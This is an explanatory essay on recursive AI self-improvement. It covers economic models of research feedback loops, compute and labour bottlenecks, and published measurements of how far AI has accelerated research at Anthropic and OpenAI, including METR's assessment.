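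The clearest division was over how hard it would be to automate AI research. Most of those at the leading companies saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected large obstacles. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had themselves seen earlier objections fail, while sceptics noted that the companies need to impress investors. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked seeming "a bit of a crackpot".

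We can't infer from the study what share of all AI researchers hold these views. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample probably contains many people with a special interest in the question. The interviews took place a year before AI's mathematical results of 2026, which might have changed some minds.

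Eleven of the researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce as many ideas as anyone wants.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected them to release it. Keeping it internal would stop competitors from using it for their own research and leave the company more chips for its experiments. But several participants doubted that any company could do this for long, because it has to show investors growing revenue, and because employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

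## What decides whether self-improvement speeds up or fades?

In the speed explosion that Yudkowsky described in 1996, each doubling of an AI's speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 18 months, all the doublings together take 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

Another AI starts with an ability of 1. It gains half of that in its first round of self-improvement, and in each later round it gains half as much as in the round before:

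1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

The system's ability never passes twice its starting level, however many rounds of improvement it completes. Every version is better than the one that built it in both cases, but speed grows faster and faster because the rounds get shorter, while ability levels off because the gains get smaller.

Ability can eventually pass any level even if each gain is smaller than the last. Gains of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would be enough, although ability would take more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10. The total time can also grow without limit even though each round is shorter than the last, as it would if the rounds took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on.

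Forethought, a research organisation, traces the halving series to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Forethought's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a process made of separate rounds reaches infinity in finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and the gains add up without limit. If the rounds are too slow for that, even enormous gains per round add up to a finite total in any finite period.

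Real rounds of self-improvement have a minimum length, which rules out infinite speed but still allows very rapid growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. If no doubling in the series above could take less than three months, the AI would be 16 times as fast after three years, instead of infinitely fast. Its speed would then multiply by 16 every year.

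### How the loop adds up

Cunningham and colleagues build their economic model one link at a time, starting with research that people do without AI. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing. Efficiency rose about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, measured by the computing needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

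The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The most important elasticity is how much the yearly improvement changes as efficiency rises. Suppose efficiency is 100 and researchers add 50 a year, which is 50% growth. When efficiency reaches 200, they have to add 100 a year to keep growing at 50%. If they add only 80, growth slows to 40%, even though 80 is more than they added before. For steady growth, the yearly improvement has to rise by 1% for every 1% rise in efficiency, an elasticity of exactly 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this elasticity has been well below 1, and companies have kept growth steady only by putting more and more effort into research.

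AI adds a second route from efficiency to further improvement. Higher efficiency produces a more capable model from the same training computing, and the more capable model helps with research. The elasticities along this route multiply, and the result adds to the direct effect:

total elasticity = direct effect of efficiency on research + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research).

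With made-up values of 0.4 for the direct effect, 1.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability and 0.3 for the effect of capability on research, the total is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Progress then fades unless the laboratory keeps adding people or chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the effect of capability on research rises to 0.5, the total is 1.15 and progress accelerates by itself.

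The next table shows the growth rate of efficiency, as a multiple of its starting value, if the total elasticity stays constant.

| Total elasticity | After efficiency rises 10-fold | After it rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 32 |

For a long time, someone watching a laboratory from outside would struggle to tell a value just below the threshold, such as 0.9, from one just above it, such as 1.1. At 0.9, progress is fading, but efficiency can rise a thousandfold before its growth rate falls by half.

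With any constant value above 1, the equations eventually reach infinity because they let each improvement help with the next one immediately. Forethought's point about rounds applies here. Suppose the total elasticity is 2, and ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If growth is continuous, ability becomes infinite after one year. If each improvement has to wait for a yearly round, ability grows very fast but stays finite, reaching 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after five years.

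*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes the delay from the start and arrives at the same threshold of 1. In its model, extra researchers or chips can speed up progress without moving a laboratory across the threshold, so fast progress isn't evidence of self-amplification. The length of the development cycle also limits the pace. If each small improvement leads to twice as much improvement one cycle later, and a cycle takes six months, the effect can't double faster than every six months, however much research effort is added. The threshold can apply to a whole industry too. If two laboratories each score 0.6 on their own work and each gain 0.5 from the other's discoveries, together they score 1.1.

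### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product has to exceed 1:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency.

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. To keep self-improvement from fading, the remaining factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index, such as the one-point gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, has to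 make AI research about 15% more productive.

Their estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers estimated that using Claude gave them about a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded. By this calculation, the loop was not yet strong enough, since 15% per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

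The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it is the engineers' own impression. It also describes only people's work, and research needs other inputs too. Both problems suggest that the true gain per point is below 9%. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold.

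The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on efficiency tripling each year, and the same paper lists other estimates from 2.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which reverses the conclusion. With 2.5-fold growth, it rises to 18%. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, which would put the threshold between 8% and 13%. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI workers, so Cunningham and colleagues had to guess.

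They also describe another way to estimate the gain per point. Older studies imply that one more point is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more AI workers. The benefit to research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the AI workers' share of research spending. For an overall benefit of 15%, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI workers if a point is worth 30% more workers, and all of it if a point is worth 15% more. The loop could therefore strengthen even if models kept improving at the same rate, because each improvement would benefit a larger part of the work as the AI workers' share of spending grew.

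In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 15% and 9% figures are more useful for deciding what laboratories should measure than for forecasting.

### Faster at what?

The calibration treats capability as one number, but only the narrow capabilities that make training more efficient have to improve for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate by itself. Broader capabilities could lag behind, perhaps because a laboratory lacked the data to teach them.

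Differences in feedback make this split more likely. Chan and colleagues point out that models in mathematics and programming already learn from whether their own attempts succeed, and that AI research offers some of the same quick feedback, while biology often doesn't.

Even narrow progress can stop after a spurt. If training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Efficiency has not quite doubled, and it can't double until AI improves the other process too. Other gains have a fixed limit. If a program uses half of what its chips can theoretically do, rewriting it can at most double its speed on the same chips.

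Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR that shows something like a spurt. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding improvements for around $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about AI in general.

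An acceleration that starts narrow may also spread. An AI that only tries to improve its test scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and such models could soon pick up many other skills. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but we can't calculate from their equations how long it would stay narrow.

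### More researchers, the same chips

AI could add the equivalent of many thousands of researchers to a laboratory long before the supply of chips could grow in proportion. The effect would depend on whether thinking can replace experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A common formula, with equal weights on labour and computing, is

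output = (½ × computing<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + ½ × labour<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>)<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>.

When *σ* is 0.5, output is 2 / (1/computing + 1/labour). With ten times the labour and the same computing, output is 2 / (1 + 0.1), or about 1.8 times what it was. When *σ* is exactly 1, output is the square root of labour times computing. The table shows the multiple of output for larger increases in labour with the same number of chips.

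| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

With ten times the labour, output in the three cases differs by a factor of little more than two. With a thousand times the labour, one laboratory only doubles its output while another raises it 266-fold. We could therefore learn little from small increases in staff about the effect of an enormous one.

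Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure *σ* in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared research computing per employee with the price of labour relative to computing. If companies bought much more computing per employee as it got cheaper, computing and labour are probably good substitutes.

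Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which would make a computing bottleneck unlikely. But frontier models grew much larger over those years, and an experiment big enough to be informative in 2014 might have been useless in 2024. They therefore repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments near the size of the latest models each company could run, and got −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

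The two estimates disagree because computing became cheaper by one measure and more expensive by the other. The price of a single calculation fell steeply compared with wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because experiments became so much larger. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This means they were replacing people with chips if the first measure is the right one, or paying more for experiments they couldn't do without if the second is.

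We can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts final training runs at 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, with experiments using the other 90%. The two ratios are far apart, though different definitions may explain part of the gap.

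The pace of self-improvement depends partly on how much small experiments can reveal about large models. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs. Other discoveries seem to need scale, since it is hard to see how experiments on GPT-2 could have led to today's reasoning models. Switching to smaller experiments also gives only a one-time gain. To escape the bottleneck as models grow, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs. Or a laboratory short of chips could stop making its models bigger and look for methods that work well at a smaller scale, as university researchers often do.

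Much of the case for an explosion depends on the answer. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else limited progress. But that assumes more thinkers are enough. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, with equal weights and *σ* equal to 1, the return would have to exceed 2 to sustain an acceleration, which is above that range. If *σ* were below 1, progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

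People can be a bottleneck in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* models research as many tasks that can't easily replace each other, some of which only people can do. In the strictest version, where research needs every task in fixed proportions, a laboratory that automated 90% of the tasks could move all its staff to the other 10% and get at most ten times as much done. Running AI more cheaply wouldn't raise that limit, but a more capable AI that cut the human share to 5% would double it.

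All these limits are based on a fixed supply of chips. But better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this financial loop can push the combined feedback over the threshold when the research loop alone is too weak. The financial loop is slower, because a company can install a better algorithm in a day but can't build a data centre that quickly.

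### Is one fast researcher worth ten ordinary ones?

The formulas so far count labour as a total, so ten AIs at human speed are the same as one AI at ten times human speed. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) gives a simple formula for the time a team takes, which shows when this is reasonable:

time = work / number of workers + coordination cost × number of workers.

Liang's illustrative figures for a team without AI are 5,000 days of work and half a day of coordination per worker. Ten workers need 505 days, and one worker at ten times the speed needs 500.5. A hundred workers need 100 days, while one worker at a hundred times the speed needs about 50. A thousand workers need 505 days, the same as ten workers, because they spend nearly all their time coordinating, while one worker at a thousand times the speed needs 5.5 days.

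These figures are invented, and AIs may coordinate better than people. But the difference matters for near-human AI because there would be so many AIs. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

Economists usually account for this loss with a "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Greenblatt and Lifland assume in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that the effect gets worse as a company grows. They use an exponent of 0.7 for going from 800 to 4,000 staff, so five times the staff achieves 5<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 3.1, times as much. For going from 4,000 to 200,000 they use 0.3, so fifty times the staff achieves 50<sup>0.3</sup>, or only about 3.2, times as much.

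Greenblatt and Lifland use these figures to compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing. NormalCorp has 4,000 staff and a year to work. SlowCorp has only a week and 800 staff, none better than the average researcher at a leading company. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AIs, all as good as the best human researchers and fast enough to do 50 years of work in one. Most people would expect SlowCorp to do badly, and Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress within a tenth of its year. They argue that if losing so much labour is that harmful, gaining a similar amount should help about as much. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

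Even this guess allows for heavy losses, since AutomatedCorp does 2,500 times as much thinking as NormalCorp, and better thinking, but makes only 20 times the progress. But the guess also assumes that computing is not a severe bottleneck. With *σ* at 0.5 in the formula above, 2,500 times the labour would only double the output.

The argument from SlowCorp is weaker if labour and computing have to stay in balance. A farm that loses 99% of its water will lose most of its wheat, but it will hardly grow any more if it gets a hundred times the water it needs. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's balance is special, since AI researchers have increased their computing more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and the extra computing has kept helping. A sceptic can answer that the number of full-scale experiments has grown far less, because the models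 have grown too. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this same point.

Tests of current models suggest that running more copies and thinking for longer are not interchangeable. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams (2026)* ran up to about 100 copies of a small Chinese model, Qwen3.8-27B, and kept the best result. When the copies worked separately, the first 20 achieved 60% to 94% of the gain, depending on the task. Copies working in teams kept improving for longer, and between 10 and 20 copies, each additional copy raised the score by 1.27% in teams and 0.64% when working separately. The best arrangement was several moderate-sized teams rather than one team of a hundred.

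*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation (2026)* compared one long attempt with several separate attempts using the same total compute. Separate attempts helped only when each had enough compute to make progress, and newer models generally gained less from them than older ones. As models get better at using long runs of thought, speed should become more valuable relative to running more copies, because a faster model can finish a longer run in the same time.

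Some calculations are hard to divide among computers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis (2025)* gives the example of cellular automata such as the Game of Life, in which each state of the grid depends on the one before. A thousand computers can share the work of updating a large grid, but they can't start on step 500 until they finish step 499. Computer scientists generally believe that many such problems have no parallel shortcut, although nobody has proved it.

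### Do insights have to come one at a time?

Liang argues that each scientific breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the last, so adding more AIs doesn't bring the next one sooner. If about 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, automating the routine work entirely would make science at most ten times faster. Liang notes that this fits Amodei's forecast for biology.

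Liang's main model instead describes how much human effort it takes to direct an AI. It treats a task as a series of decisions, a fixed share of which are too new for the AI to make without a person. Human effort then grows in proportion to the size of the task, however good the AI is at the rest. Liang admits that this is "essentially bookkeeping", because the result follows directly from the assumptions. The paper's simulations use the same assumptions, so they can't test them.

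The two assumptions that matter most here are that the AI doesn't learn during a task and that people supply the goals. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if the AI does learn during a task, since each decision could then make the next less novel. An AI that pursues its own goals is outside the model's scope, yet Liang applies the model to self-improvement by letting "human effort" stand for the AI's own effort. That step needs a separate argument, because the original limit came from decisions that only a person could make, and an AI that could make them itself would not face that limit.

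The claim that insights come in sequence could still be true, but Liang asserts it without measuring it. Adding human scientists has brought disappointing returns, which fits the claim but would also fit ideas getting harder to find. In OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, a model solved many problems separately, which shows that some important discoveries don't depend on each other. But those problems were already well defined, and a new approach to AI might depend on a long series of ideas that nobody can state in advance.

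If Liang is right, faster thinking becomes more important. The tenfold limit applies only while insights arrive at human speed. Liang accepts that an AI that thought a hundred times faster could get through a year's worth of insights in less than four days.

AI research usually requires training runs as well as ideas, and faster thinking doesn't shorten those runs. Chan and colleagues suggest getting around this by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by making training efficient enough to reach the same ability with less of it. It is unclear how much either can help.

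## What do the records of AI research show so far?

AI companies now publish figures on how much work AI does in their laboratories, and outside evaluators have examined some of the evidence. Most of these figures measure only one step between faster work and better AI. Engineers can write more code without getting more research done. A laboratory can do more research without its models improving sooner if it lacks the chips to test its ideas. Models can also get better at well-defined tasks while remaining poor at inventing new methods.

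### How much research is in the extra code?

Anthropic reports that the amount of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of just suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports, based on the company's securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

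Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and one of its examples shows why. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no manager would have put someone on that job for four years, so the fixes were worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

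Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much research the extra code represents, in a note that METR (2026) published in July. In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and

research output = code<sup>½</sup> × other work<sup>½</sup>.

If code rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This figure barely changes if coding is a better or worse substitute for the other work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

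| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Speed-up of research work overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If coding is a poor substitute for the rest of the job, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster, so producing eight times the code means coding became far more than eight times faster. If it is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and some of the extra code comes from the extra hours. The two effects almost cancel out.

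The estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.8 times as wordy as a person's, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output falls to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush is more doubtful. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is nearly worthless, engineers are producing only 2.7 times as much useful code, and the overall gain is 1.6.

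Kwa's formula would give a gain of 6.7 for the later figure. Researchers are unlikely to have become more than twice as productive from one quarter to the next. Most of the jump more likely comes from engineers asking for code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, and the volume of code becomes a worse measure of productivity as code gets easier to produce.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if correct, it is weak evidence of how much faster the research went. If people spent no time on that 26% and worked as before on the rest, they could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much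 work. The true gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

### What people feel and what a clock shows

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. Anthropic asked them how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the answer plausible.

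People can misjudge whether AI speeds up their work. In the first half of 2025, METR had experienced programmers work on real tasks from projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI, but the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had reduced their time by about 20% (METR, 2025).

The models used in the trial are now outdated. When METR ran a follow-up, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them unaided. AI would presumably have helped most with these tasks, so METR considers the speed-up in the follow-up a lower limit. But the gap between felt and measured time is still a reason to distrust polls. METR (2026) also judged that an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff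 used Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A survey can also mislead even if everyone answers accurately, because people who save time on a task may have taken it on only because AI made it easy. A survey that METR (2026) described in May therefore asks separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what the worker, team or management would find worth having). The 800 fixes would score far higher on speed than on value.

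### From faster staff to faster progress

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety organisation, takes the fourfold answer at its word and works out what would follow. It reads "four times" in a demanding way. AI would have to be as useful to the company as having all its technical staff do everything four times faster, meetings and thinking included. The post then assumes that

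research progress = (speed of staff)<sup>0.55</sup> × (experimental compute)<sup>0.45</sup>.

With the same chips, staff who work four times faster produce 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1, times as much research progress. Research accounts for only about two-thirds of AI progress, by the post's estimate, and larger training runs account for the rest. AI as a whole therefore advances

⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75 times as fast.

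The exponents are guesses. According to the post, 0.3 and 0.7 are somewhat plausible values for staff speed, and they would give 1.3 and 2.1. The post's guess in April 2026 was that AI made Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times faster, which would speed up progress by less than a fifth.

Kwa's estimate can go through the same formula, with or without Rush's discounts.

| Multiple of the level without AI | All code equally useful | With Rush's discounts |
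|---|---|---|
| Useful code per engineer | 8 | 2.7 |
| Speed of staff | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Research progress | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| AI progress | 1.5 | 1.2 |

So eight times the code may have meant AI progress that was 20% to 50% faster. This leaves out any help AI gave with work other than coding, which would raise both columns. Anthropic had said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. If that uplift was fourfold, staff would have to work 40 times faster. The post is very sceptical of this, and by its own formula, 5.3 times faster would be enough. Anthropic and the post differ by the same small change in assumptions that turns a modest effect into a dramatic one, which is a good reason to measure progress itself.

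### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with data from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. METR's team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, was at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

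METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the real speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

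METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Readers can't check these last two conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing. The reasons for thinking that AI caused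 most of the acceleration are missing too. The full evidence wouldn't settle everything, since METR says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation and that researchers on both sides remain very uncertain.

Anthropic's public risk report of August was more cautious than the private version. It said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in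 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through Redwood's chain to estimate how much faster the staff must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better methods alone would have to arrive about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If experimental compute and labour matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, a factor of four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner when progress is fast, so the help from AI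 has to keep growing to hold progress at twice its former rate. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that labour has to increase by a factor of about ten.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the tenfold figure. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because self-reports have been much higher than measurements before and the tenfold figure assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration. If something else caused part of it, a gain of less than tenfold could explain the rest.

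### Why did Anthropic speed up?

A change in training method could explain much of the speed-up. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers are right, and from 2024 companies used this on a large scale to train models that reason at length. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast that year. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of increase also about doubled. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from the new method later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough.

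This would also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right. We could begin to tell if Anthropic's progress kept getting faster, because a single change of method should raise the rate only once, while growing help from AI could keep raising it.

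Model size may also matter. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, the acceleration is real, but part of the apparent doubling is a one-time jump. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope.

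More computing power may still explain part of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but laboratories also use chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more chips for testing their ideas. If it increased experimental compute in proportion to the gain in labour, labour would account for 55% of the effect and chips for 45%, by Redwood's formula. AI's own share would then be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. How far this applies to Anthropic depends on how many chips it added.

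The same question affects the assessment's conclusion about bottlenecks. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, extra labour can at most double research output on the same chips. Davidson infers that a limit this strict is now ruled out, because AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress by adding labour, though shortages of computing could still limit progress later. If Anthropic had added chips in step with the labour, the doubling would be much weaker evidence against a bottleneck. Davidson also notes that anyone who doubts AI's role must explain the faster progress another way. If AI added little labour, research must have yielded more per unit of effort than people thought, which would strengthen a different link in the self-improvement loop.

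Cotra compares the tenfold gain to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. The comparison describes how much the help is worth and doesn't mean that fast thinking produced it. Language models wrote many times faster than people long before late 2025, and the standard services of 2026 still run at around 50 tokens a second, about what an older chip could manage. The change was in how much the models could do with their tokens. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times its old level in the next quarter, when staff were using Mythos Preview.

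Better models are therefore the most likely reason that AI became so much more useful to researchers, and running many copies then multiplied the benefit. A company could have run many copies of the 2024 models just as easily, but they would have helped much less. None of these records isolates the effect of serial speed. Measuring that effect would take an experiment in which similar research teams used the same model, some at its standard speed and others at, say, ten times that speed.

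### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR's time horizon measures progress on a different scale: how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software-based tasks, and that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had previously doubled every seven months, so the pace has roughly doubled on this measure too.

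Such trends depend heavily on which models are chosen. Anthropic illustrates the acceleration with Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which managed tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6, which managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length doubled about 4.5 times in the first year and three times in the second, so progress would appear to be slowing if these were the only models considered. Time horizons also don't measure how long a model takes, only how hard a task it can do. A model that does 27 hours of human work in ten minutes gets the same score as one that needs a week.

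OpenAI has published a record that goes back further and leaves out reinforcement learning. It shows the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that a model gave to the right continuation used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

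This is surprising because each tenfold increase in computing usually reduces loss by less than the last. Reinforcement learning can't be the cause either, since the measurements come before that stage of training.

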